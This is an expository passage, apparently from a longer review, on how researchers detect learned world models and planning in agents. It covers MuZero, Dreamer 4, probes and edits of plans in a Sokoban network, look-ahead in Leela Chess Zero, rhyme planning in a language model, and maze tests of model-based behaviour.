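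The navigator's memory also contained little about its distant future. Decoders could predict its position 10 steps ahead better than chance, but over longer periods they failed to predict when it would have to turn back. The researchers point out that an agent that foresaw a dead end would have avoided it. The evidence for a record of hidden walls is therefore much stronger than the evidence for forecasts of where each route would lead.

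Agents that can see may not need such a record. When the researchers applied the floor-plan decoder to an agent with a depth camera, the untrained network's memory gave slightly better overlap than the trained one's (42.9 against 40.1 per cent), though the trained memory did better on a measure that weighted free and blocked space equally. The researchers suggest that maps arise only when a task has no easier solution. The pole-swinging agents are consistent with this, since they learned a predictor only when they couldn't see enough to manage without one.

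### When the agent consults its model

When an agent is built with a transition model, researchers can study when the agent uses the model without first having to find it. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, in which the agent uses the model to select an action, from background planning, in which it uses the model to update its policy.

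*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes MuZero, which plans at decision time using three learned functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value and the probability of each next move. Before acting, MuZero uses these functions to build a tree of possible futures, adding one predicted state per simulation. It runs 800 simulations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games, then chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

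MuZero receives no new observations during its tree search and generates the candidate actions itself. Its design therefore guarantees most of what the cut-off procedure is meant to detect, but not that the predictions are correct.

V-JEPA 2-AC does something similar with a robot arm. As *V-JEPA 2* (2025) explains, a video network first turns each camera image into a set of numerical features. A predictor, trained on less than 62 hours of robot video, then estimates how those features will change after each movement. To give the robot a task, the user supplies an image of the desired result. The robot looks for the sequence of movements that minimises

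‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁,

where z is the set of features of the current image, s is the position of the arm and its gripper, P gives the features predicted after all T movements, and z_goal is the set of features of the goal image. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean adding up the absolute differences. The search starts with random sequences, keeps the ones that come closest to the goal, draws new sequences similar to those, and repeats. The robot then makes only the first movement, takes a new image and plans again. Each cut-off therefore lasts only as long as one round of planning, which limits how far prediction errors can build up.

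The Dreamer agents learn from a model in the background. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents a version that was the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces a later version, Dreamer 4, which learned to collect diamonds from recordings of play, without playing the game during training. Getting a diamond takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

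Dreamer 4 first trains a world model to predict video frames from earlier frames and actions, then trains a policy inside that model. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the model generates the next frame, and other learned components estimate the reward and long-term value. Training makes an action more likely if its imagined result was better than expected, and less likely if it was worse. In the real game, the policy chooses an action directly from the frames so far, without using the model to generate future frames.

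Dreamer 4 therefore predicts and evaluates the consequences of many actions that it ends up avoiding, but it does so during training. When it acts, it uses only the policy that those comparisons shaped. Like a cached value, the policy keeps the result of a comparison but not the predicted states behind it. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes the Dreamer methods as using simulated data only to compute the policy.

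One could confirm the difference by corrupting each agent's predictions of future states just before it acts. MuZero and V-JEPA 2-AC would choose differently, while Dreamer 4 would choose as before until someone retrained its policy on the corrupted predictions. The experimenter would have to corrupt only the generated frames, because Dreamer 4's policy takes its input from the same network that makes the predictions. Damaging the whole network would change the agent's behaviour without showing that it plans.

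| System | Vehicle | Consumer | Severed connection | When the model or memory is in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with observational dropout | Generated observation | Policy | Real observation at that step | While acting, for the action just taken |
| Recipient of a blind navigator's memory | Transplanted memory | Recipient's policy | Position and heading readings | While acting |
| MuZero | Predicted hidden state | Tree search | Observations later than the current one | Before each choice, for many possible actions |
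| V-JEPA 2-AC | Predicted image features | Search for the best movements | Images later than the current one | Before each movement, for many possible movements |
| Dreamer 4 | Imagined frames | Training procedure that updates the policy | The game itself | Only in training |

### Models that need to be right only about value

The cut-off procedure compares predicted states with true ones, which can be misleading for MuZero. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the model only to predict rewards, values and the moves that the search would choose. Its hidden state did not have to match the true state of the game, or even contain enough information to reconstruct the screen.

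Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give this approach a precise form. A basic step in judging a policy π is to update the value of a state s from the values of the states that may come next:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)].

Here the policy π chooses the action a, the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′, v assigns a value to each state, and γ is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they produce the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

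Suppose turning left takes the delivery robot to bay B, but its model predicts bay C. There is no immediate reward, γ is 0.9, and both bays have a value of 10. The true model and the wrong one both give turning left a value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the error doesn't affect the robot's choice. If a new job reduces the value of bay C to 2, the wrong model gives turning left a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, when the correct value is still 9.

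Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the sets leaves fewer and fewer equivalent models, until only a perfect model of the environment remains. They also derive how quickly this happens. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the transition models that remain equivalent to the true one have at most

|S| × (|S| × |A| − m × k)

degrees of freedom, meaning numbers that can still vary. With 10 states and 4 actions, an unrestricted transition model has 360. With all 10 independent functions but only one policy, the formula still allows up to 300, because a single policy reveals little about actions it doesn't take. With four independent policies as well, the limit is zero.

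MuZero learns from the moves it makes. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), minimising MuZero's training loss also minimises a measure of value equivalence for the policy that collected the data, under a modest smoothness assumption. This result doesn't cover other policies, and planning is useful only if it can find a better policy than the one that collected the data.

A researcher who cuts off MuZero's observations should therefore check predicted rewards and values as well as states. Correct values for many different action sequences would show that the model is good enough for planning the current task, even if a probe couldn't recover the board. But if the agent has to plan for a new goal, details that the model wasn't trained to get right may matter.

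### MuZero's predictions for actions it rarely takes

He and colleagues carried out such a check. They trained 30 MuZero agents on each of two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. From a given state, they fed a sequence of h actions into the learned model and into the real environment, and measured

|Σ γᵏ rₖ − Σ γᵏ uₖ|, with both sums running from k = 0 to h − 1,

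where rₖ is the real reward at step k and uₖ is the reward that the model predicts.

Even for the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero only for short sequences and grew steadily with their length. The researchers then tested every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later, clearly so in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. An agent can't reliably use such a model to find a better policy, because the model's estimates for better policies are wrong.

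MuZero can still play well because its policy guides the search. At each point in the tree, the search picks the action with the highest

Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value so far, π(a) is the probability the policy gives it, N(a) is how often the search has already tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c changes only slowly. After 100 simulations, an untried action gets a bonus of 6c if its probability is 0.6, but only 0.1c if its probability is 0.01. The search may never try the unlikely action at all.

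He and colleagues removed the policy's guidance by giving every action the same probability. They also replaced the learned value estimates with random rollouts inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. Planning then worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy's guidance restored, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the improvement was much smaller than when planning used the true rules. It never beat the policy in Breakout.

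These results seem to conflict with an earlier one. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero played Go as well as its predecessor AlphaZero, which searches with the actual rules. It did so even when both searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in MuZero's training. But MuZero's policy guided those searches too, so they mostly explored moves the policy already favoured, and the model could be accurate for those moves but not for others.

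MuZero represents some of the states it considers and rejects. Its predictions are least reliable for the actions it is least likely to take, and since it seldom takes them, it collects little experience that could correct the errors.

### How much the search contributes

Hamrick and colleagues measured how planning affected MuZero's scores in eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, two Atari games and simulated robots. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 per cent and the full MuZero got 100. An agent that looked only one step ahead in training, and acted without search, had a median score of 46.7 per cent. Using a deeper search only to improve the policy raised this to 68.5 per cent, and using search only to choose actions during training raised it to 66.7. Doing both raised it to 90.3. The full MuZero differs from this last agent only in that it also searches during testing.

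Most of the benefit of planning had therefore passed into the policy by the end of training, much as it does in Dreamer. Searching at test time mattered a great deal in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, but little in most other tasks. He and colleagues found that the full search did substantially better than the policy alone in all three of their tasks, so the size of the effect depends on the task. A good move by MuZero is weak evidence that the search was responsible, and one has to check whether the policy would have made the same move without searching.

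Hamrick and colleagues also replaced MuZero's selective search with one that tries every action in turn. Performance collapsed, even when the search used a perfect simulator of the environment. This was probably because the learned value function assigned the wrong values to states that follow unlikely actions, even when those states were predicted correctly. A test of prediction error alone would miss this problem.

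In one test of unfamiliar states, agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in Minipacman, a simple maze game, and then played mazes of a different kind. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but performance dropped sharply beyond that, probably because prediction errors built up over longer rollouts. Searching with a perfect simulator helped somewhat more, but the agents still did much worse than agents trained on the new mazes. Planning could thus compensate for only a little unfamiliarity, even with accurate predictions.

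### Tests on states missing from the training data

Tests of newer world models find similar weaknesses. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which describes a shared platform for such tests, reports that two models' errors on a block-pushing task compounded over rollouts and grew as the test data moved away from the training data. The paper also notes that most published evaluations use short rollouts from familiar data, which would hide both effects.

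*ATLAS* (2026) measures how unfamiliar a test episode is without relying on any model's estimate of it. For each of 200 test episodes, it averages the distance from the states on an expert's path to their 50 nearest neighbours among 50,000 training states. Episodes below the median distance count as near the training data, and those above it count as far. In a task with two rooms, the paper's own method succeeded on 87.0 per cent of near episodes and 61.0 per cent of far ones, while an existing model called LeWM succeeded on 74.8 and 41.2 per cent. The gap between near and far episodes was about 15 points for both models in a cube-moving task and about 6 points in a block-pushing task.

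The models kept much of their ability on far episodes, which is some evidence that they do more than recall training examples. But splitting at the median always puts half the episodes in the far group, even if all of them are familiar. Far episodes may also be harder for other reasons, such as a longer or more awkward route, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole gap in performance.

*AnyGoal* (2026) measures prediction and planning separately. It trains each model on one set of tasks, then tests the model on the same tasks and on versions with different goals, which involve unfamiliar combinations of states and actions. It records how much the rollout error changes and how often the agent succeeds when planning 25 steps ahead. Both measures are necessary because a model that predicts images can have a low average error and still miss a small change that decides whether the task succeeds.

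Planning itself can take a model into unfamiliar states. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) examines planners that repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions to improve its predicted result. Nothing keeps these actions close to the training data, so the planner tends to find sequences whose results the model badly overestimates. A robot with such a planner might choose the right-hand corridor because its model wrongly predicts that the robot can drive through the crate.

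The paper's remedy is to run the planner's actions in an accurate simulator and train the model further on the states the simulator produces. This makes the model more reliable on the states those actions lead to, but it also adds those states to the training data, so a researcher who wants to test the improved model on states it wasn't trained on has to find new ones.

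## Finding plans inside a network and changing them

Researchers who know where an agent's transition model is can feed it candidate actions and check its predictions. The Sokoban agent that Bush and colleagues studied has no component designed to predict the next state, so any plans it makes must be in the same activations that produce its moves. They decoded what the agent was going to do, tracked how the decoded plan changed as the network computed, and then edited the plan.

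### The game and the player

Their version of Sokoban has an 8 × 8 grid with walls, four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box by walking into it. It can't pull boxes, and it can't push one into a wall or another box, so a box in a corner can never be moved out. The player loses 0.01 points for each step and 1 point for pushing a box off a target. It gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. Nothing in the game is random, and the player sees the whole board.

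The network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one move to the next. It has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. Before each move, it updates all three layers three times, and Bush and colleagues call each update a tick. After 250 million steps of training, the player solved 97.3 per cent of levels it had not trained on.

Bush and colleagues count a system as a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. They used probes to look for plans, looked for signs of evaluation in how the plans developed, and intervened to test whether the plans influenced the player's moves.

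### Decoding the plan

For each square, they probed for the direction in which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each feature can be up, down, left or right, or "never" if the move won't happen. If the player is about to push a box two squares to the right and leave it there, the push feature is "right" on the box's current square and the next one, and "never" on the square where the box ends up.

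The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers for a single square in one layer. Because most squares are "never" for both features, a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For "right", precision is the share of the probe's "right" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of actual "right" squares that the probe finds. In the second layer, the probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for the four push directions. The same kind of probe on the raw board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the fourth.

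That baseline is easy to beat because a single square of the raw board contains almost no information about where a box will go. Probes that read a 3 × 3 patch are a better comparison. For push directions, they scored 0.93 to 0.94 on the second layer's activations and 0.40 to 0.42 on the raw board. But a 3 × 3 patch of the raw board covers only part of the board, while the activations for one square can include information from all of it. The comparison therefore shows that the network brings information about distant squares to each square, though a simple probe might still succeed if it could read the whole raw board.

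Bush and colleagues also tested whether the player stores its plan as a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right". They trained probes on a whole layer to predict the player's move one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the whole raw board, even though they had 64 times as many parameters as the single-square probes. The plan is therefore more like arrows drawn on a map, which show the routes but not the order in which the player will follow them.

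### Signs that the player evaluates its plans

The decoded routes grow over successive ticks, forward from boxes and backward from targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network first encodes routes that take two boxes to the same target, then reroutes one box to a different target. In others, it drops a route through a corridor that is impossible because the player could never get behind the box to push it. Bush and colleagues designed these levels to make the plans easy to see. The examples fit a search that evaluates plans, but they don't establish why the network drops a route.

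They then held the player still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The decoded plan matched the player's later behaviour better as the ticks went by. A search would produce this improvement, but so would any network that settles gradually on a decision, because the labels record what the player eventually did.

In a more informative set of levels, a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor that leads to another box and target. Pushing the first box onto the nearer target earns a point at once but seals the corridor. The player solved at least half of the levels without extra time when the corridor was two squares long. To solve that many, it needed two extra steps when the corridor was ten squares long and three when it was fourteen. With extra time, the decoded path extended from the far end of the corridor back toward the entrance, and the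 player's plan changed when the path reached the entrance.

The delay shows that facts about the far end of the corridor affect the first push. A simpler rule, such as "keep the entrance clear if there is a box at the far end", might also take longer to apply in a long corridor because information has to travel across the grid.

### Changing the plan

A linear probe has a vector of weights for each answer it can give. To make the network encode "never" or "right" on a square, Bush and colleagues added the vector for that answer to the square's activations:

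g′ = g + w,

where g is the set of 32 numbers for the square in one layer and w is the probe's vector.

The researchers designed levels that could be solved by either a short route or a longer one. The routes were for the player in one type of level and for a box in the other. They made 25 levels of each type and rotated and reflected them to get 200. Without intervention, the player always took the short route. The intervention added the "never" vector to squares on the short route at every step, and added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the player or the box had set off along it. It counted as a success only if the player solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also tried random vectors of similar size.

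| Success rate (%) | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path, probe vectors | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Player's path, random vectors | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The probe vectors clearly did more than disturb the network, though random vectors sometimes worked too. Leaving out the step of marking the short route "never" reduced success sharply for the player's path and much less for the box's route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network plans the two differently, and that its plans for the player depend more on avoiding certain squares.

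These results show that the decoded features direct behaviour, in roughly Ward's sense, but not that the network predicts consequences. Another experiment comes closer to showing that. It used 200 levels with a corridor that the player could seal by mistake, and without extra time the player solved none of them. Bush and colleagues edited only the square at the corridor's entrance, so that the network encoded a future step into the corridor, and didn't change the encoded plan for the box. When they made this edit in the second layer, the player often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level.

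The researchers had supplied one part of a plan, and the network changed another part to fit. Editing the box's route instead worked no better than random vectors in the second layer, but it worked well in the third. The researchers infer that the network detects conflicts between its plans either in the second layer or between the second and third. A signal that only triggered the next step wouldn't change another part of the plan. The network must somehow register that a box on the entrance square is incompatible with walking through it, although it could have learned this as a rule about neighbouring squares without predicting the whole board.

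### Levels unlike those in training

Bush and colleagues also decoded plans in levels that differed from the training levels. The network still formed routes connecting boxes to targets when there were five or six of each instead of four. It also formed routes when the player was missing from the board and nothing could move. In some levels without a player, the routes later vanished, and the researchers can't explain why.

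They also added and removed walls during play. In all five examples they show of a new wall blocking the planned route, the network found another route. When removing a wall opened a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the old route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones. If so, it detects blocked routes more reliably than new shortcuts.

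These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate. Recall of whole levels is unlikely to explain them, because every training level had a player and these have none. Recall of smaller patterns is harder to rule out, because each stretch of wall and floor could have resembled ones in the training levels.

### Weights that extend a route

A decoded plan shows which route the network has selected, but not how the network determines that a box pushed right moves one square to the right. Two networks could encode the same route even if one computed it from the effects of pushes and the other assembled it from familiar patterns. To tell them apart, researchers have to look at the weights that produce the route.

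Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, did this for a separately trained network of the same design. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. The researchers inspected all the channels and identified 59 that carry paths. A "box right" channel, for instance, is active on squares from which the agent will push a box right. Some channels store moves up to about ten steps ahead and others store moves about ten to fifty steps ahead, so the network can plan to push two boxes off the same square in different directions at different times.

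Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for the other 37 channels. There are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still lowered the share by 41.3 per cent. Editing the channels also changed the player's next move more reliably than using probes. It succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time for box movements, compared with 82.5 per cent for probes, and 53.2 per cent of the time for the player's own movements, compared with 20.7 per cent. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes had given weight to some channels that only correlated with the plan.

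The network extends routes with kernels, which are small grids of weights that determine how activity on a square affects the squares around it. In the "box right" channels, these weights pass activity one square to the right. Leaving out the other inputs, the main effect is

new activity at (x + 1, y) = w × old activity at (x, y),

where w is a positive weight. In the "box down" channels, the weights pass activity one square down instead. The network therefore encodes the change of position that each action causes. Other weights carry routes backward from targets, and others turn corners, for example by passing activity from "down" to "right". The extension stops at a target or an obstacle.

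Suppose a box is in column 2 of an empty row and a target is in column 5. "Right" becomes active in column 2, where the box is, and in column 4, because a push from there would put the box on the target. The forward weights extend the route from column 2 to column 3, where it meets the part built backward from the target. The network now has all three pushes it needs, before the box has moved.

The kernels are closer to a transition model than a decoded plan is. A transition model takes an encoded state and a possible action and produces the encoded next state, which was the computation missing in Othello-GPT. The kernels do this for a box's position, even for pushes that the player never makes. Because the network uses the same weights on every square, a rule it learned in one part of the board applies everywhere else.

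The network's design already arranges the activations as a grid and connects neighbouring squares, so training only had to find which neighbour goes with which action. Taufeeque and colleagues also find that the network handles each box separately and has no unified representation of the state. A one-square shift doesn't capture whether a push is possible, because that depends on whether the player can get behind the box, and therefore on where the other boxes are. So they claim only to have found some components of a transition model.

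### Signals that prune blocked routes

When a route runs into a wall, the wall square produces negative activity, which the same kernels spread back along the route, weakening it. Channels for different directions on the same square also suppress one another, so only the strongest stays active. When the researchers removed the connections between two such channels, two equally good routes both stayed active.

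The researchers traced the pruning in a 20 × 20 level where the route growing back from the target reached a fork. The stronger branch went up, turned and hit a wall. Negative activity then travelled back to the fork, and the other branch grew and joined the route coming from the box. When the researchers made the activity at the wall positive instead, the network drew its route straight through the wall and didn't find the correct one.

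They repeated the test with cases from 512 levels in which a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases for the channels that store distant moves and 48.9 per cent for the channels that store near ones. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative activity in the near-term channels, such as choosing between directions.

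These experiments provide some of the best evidence about states that an agent considers and rejects. In the 20 × 20 level, the researchers changed the encoded result of one route from blocked to open without changing the observation, and the plan changed accordingly. But in the larger test, they measured only activity on the neighbouring square, not the effect on the plan. The network also seems to encode that a rejected route fails and where it fails, but not the whole board that the route would lead to.

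The network doesn't seem to compare routes by their total penalty, even though every step loses points. Taufeeque and colleagues started it with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because that route reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the network chose the shorter. It usually chooses short routes because they usually connect to the target first.

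On boards much larger than those in training, routes faded after 10 to 15 squares. The network could solve zigzag levels only up to 15 × 15. When the researchers multiplied the weights that maintain and update the network's memory by 1.2, it solved them up to 25 × 25. The rule for extending a route still worked on the larger boards, but the signal was too weak to extend it far enough. A larger multiplier made the network get stuck in loops on a 40 × 40 board.

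The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting weights, and these developed similar path channels and kernels. However, 21 of the original network's channels remain unexplained. The researchers also can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes its route needlessly. They studied only one network design and one game, so other networks may plan differently or not at all.

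### An intention or a prediction

The whole board is visible in these experiments, so the only unobserved states are future states, rejected states, and some boards unlike those in training.

Bush and colleagues labeled both of the features they probed for by what the player later does, so a decoded "right" could be an instruction, a prediction or both. In Sokoban, a successful push always moves the box exactly one square, so the instruction and the prediction match, and a higher probe score can't distinguish them.

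The interventions alone don't show whether the researchers edited an intention or a prediction, because either edit would change what the player does. A false forecast of rain, for example, would make someone take an umbrella. But the player carried out the routes that the researchers inserted, which fits an intention better than a forecast of something outside its control.

Rejected routes are more revealing because the player never carries them out. Even if such a route is a tentative intention, whether it runs into a wall depends on the board. The negative signal is therefore more likely to be a prediction about the world than the arrows on the chosen route are. In a game where the same push could move a box one square on stone and three on ice, researchers could look for separate signals for the push and for where the box would stop.

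### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess separates intentions from predictions somewhat better, because the opponent chooses a reply before the player's next move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that normally combines a network with an explicit search through possible moves. The paper examines only the network that proposes moves, with the search removed. The network receives one board, passes it through 15 layers with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, and gives every legal move a probability.

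They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that Leela couldn't, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both players' moves. If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

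To test this, they made a small change to the board, such as adding or removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered board. They then copied the activations for one square in one layer into a run on the original board. If this made the correct first move less likely, the activations they replaced had held information that Leela used to choose that move. They picked board changes that strongly affected Leela but hardly affected the weaker network, to avoid simple features that both networks would detect.

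They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct move. Replacing the tenth-layer activations for the third move's destination lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the remaining squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the one with the largest effect in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

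The researchers also found a connection that often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. It is a single entry in the table of 4,096 numbers that controls how one of the network's attention heads moves information between squares. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, while setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect. A simple probe also identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

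Some of Leela's other attention heads resemble the Sokoban kernels. Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 that do the same for bishops and 29 for rooks. These heads encode where a piece could go, and the researchers present evidence that they help the network compute the consequences of the third move. A transition model of chess would include this information about moves, but the experiments don't show that Leela encodes the complete board that would exist after the first two moves.

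The squares of the opponent's reply were less important than those of the third move, which is puzzling because a prediction of the third move should depend on the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be obvious in these puzzles, since in 83 per cent of them it lands on the same square as the first move, often to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were also weaker in the remaining puzzles. The researchers claim only that Leela looks ahead in some positions, and they chose the puzzles to make look-ahead likely.

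*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extends the analysis and finds that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance depends strongly on the position. It also reports evidence that the network processes several possible lines of play, which matters more for planning than a longer forecast of the line the network eventually selects.

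### Finding the right move and playing another

Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solved, while Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, looked at ones it failed. They fed the activations after each layer to the part of the network that turns final activations into moves, which shows what the network would play if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice after a middle layer but not after the last.

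Using criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. They required the network to give each of its later moves in the winning line a probability above 50 per cent once the preceding moves had been played. In the forgotten puzzles, the network could therefore play the rest of the line even though it did not choose the first move.

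The network still showed signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles, so it had not simply failed to look ahead. The destination of the third move affected the probability of the correct first move, and probes could still decode the future moves. The interventions had somewhat smaller effects, partly because the correct move started with a lower probability.

The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. Its last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the activations against this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. The network also outputs an estimate of the chance of winning, which was higher after the correct move than after the network's own choice in 97.0 per cent of cases.

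A network can thus look ahead and use the result to adjust the probability of a move without the result deciding which move it plays. Bush and colleagues' third requirement, that plans influence action, is therefore a matter of degree. An intervention that lowers the probability of a good move shows some influence, but to find out how often the plan determines the action, researchers also have to count the cases where something else overrides it.

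### Planned rhymes in a language model

A language model's plan may need very little knowledge of an outside world. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, internal features for possible final words, including "rabbit" and "habit", were active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word.

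The intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which fits a plan better than a last-minute choice. The active features also included a candidate rhyme that the model didn't use, which is some evidence that it represented more than one possible future.

But the future word is the model's own output. The model can plan a line ending in "rabbit" by finding a word that rhymes and building a sentence that ends with it, without predicting how anything outside the text will respond. The result is therefore good evidence of an intention that guides later choices, and much weaker evidence of a transition model.

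Taufeeque and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues' explanations rest on the effects of interventions, so they hold only for the prompts they examined. The Sokoban kernels, by contrast, are part of the network's fixed weights, so they operate on every board, including untested ones.

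## Testing behaviour after a change the agent has not acted on

Psychologists who studied rats in mazes couldn't decode or edit a rat's plans, so they had to infer from behaviour alone whether it had a model of the maze. They changed one thing about the maze, let the rat discover the change somewhere other than the starting point, then returned it to the start and recorded its first choice. The rat hadn't set out from the start since the change, so it couldn't have learned by trial and error which way to go now.

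Edward Tolman ran the best-known early experiments of this kind. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) sorts them by what changes. In latent learning experiments, the reward for reaching a state changes. A rat explores a maze without food and later finds food at one spot. If it then takes the shortest path there from the start, it must have learned the layout before it had anything to gain. In detour experiments, the state that follows from an action changes. The rat already knows the shortest path to the food, and the experimenter blocks that path.

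An experimenter could test the delivery robot similarly by letting it come across a crate while entering the right-hand corridor from the far end, then starting it at the junction and seeing which way it turns.

### One maze and three agents

Suppose a maze starts at S. Turning left leads to a and then to g1, where the reward is 10. Turning right leads to b and then to g2, where the reward is 5. There are no other rewards, and later rewards count as much as immediate ones. Three agents explore the maze until they know it well, and all three prefer to turn left.

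One agent has cached values. It stores 10 for turning left at S and 5 for turning right. Another has a transition model, so it stores that left leads to a, that a leads to g1 and so on, along with the reward at each place. The remaining agent has a successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each place after each choice. For turning left, it stores 1 visit to g1 and 0 to g2, and for turning right, 0 and 1. When it has to choose, it calculates

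value of a choice = Σ (expected visits to x × reward at x), with the sum running over all places x.

In the general case, as *Reward Bases* explains, the table of expected visits is

M = I + γT + γ²T² + …,

where T holds the probabilities of moving from each place to each other place under the agent's current policy, I counts the visit to the present place, and γ reduces the weight of later visits. The values of all places are then M times the list of rewards. Because the agent stores M separately from the rewards, it can recalculate every value as soon as a reward changes.

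The experimenter now places each agent at g1, where it learns that the reward has dropped to 0. In a separate test, the experimenter keeps the original rewards but places each agent at a and at b, where it learns that a now leads to g2 and b to g1. Turning right is the better choice in both tests.

| Agent | g1 now pays 0 | a and b have swapped destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Cached values | Left 10, right 5. It goes left. | Left 10, right 5. It goes left. |
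| Successor representation | Left 1 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0, right 0 × 0 + 1 × 5 = 5. It goes right. | Left 1 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 10, right 0 × 10 + 1 × 5 = 5. It goes left. |
| Transition model | Left to a to g1 gives 0, right to b to g2 gives 5. It goes right. | Left to a to g2 gives 5, right to b to g1 gives 10. It goes right. |

The agent using the successor representation fails after the swap because it updates the expected visit counts for a choice only after making that choice again. It may correct its counts for a and b while it is there, but its counts for the two turns at S still describe the old maze. The agent with a transition model has also never travelled from S through b to g1, but it can predict that route by combining the old fact that turning right at S leads to b with the new fact that b leads to g1.

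Russek and colleagues stress that these agents differ in kind, not just in how fast they learn. But the difference is clear only on the first choice after the change, because an agent with cached values corrects itself with practice. Suppose each update moves a stored value halfway toward the value that follows it. After g1's reward drops to 0, the value of continuing from a falls from 10 to 5 on the agent's first trip left. The value of turning left at S stays at 10, because a's value was still 10 when the agent arrived there. It falls to 7.5 on the second trip and 5 on the third. By the fifth trip the agent goes right, and its behaviour matches that of an agent with a model.

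### Changes that a successor representation misses

A successor representation can fail even when only a reward changes. Suppose b has another exit, to g3, where the reward is 1. The agent has learned to take the exit to g2, so it stores 1 visit to g2 and 0 to g3 for turning right at S. The experimenter then shows the agent, at g3, that the reward there is now 20. The agent still values turning right at 1 × 5 + 0 × 20 = 5 and goes left for 10. An agent with a transition model would consider both exits from b and go right for 20.

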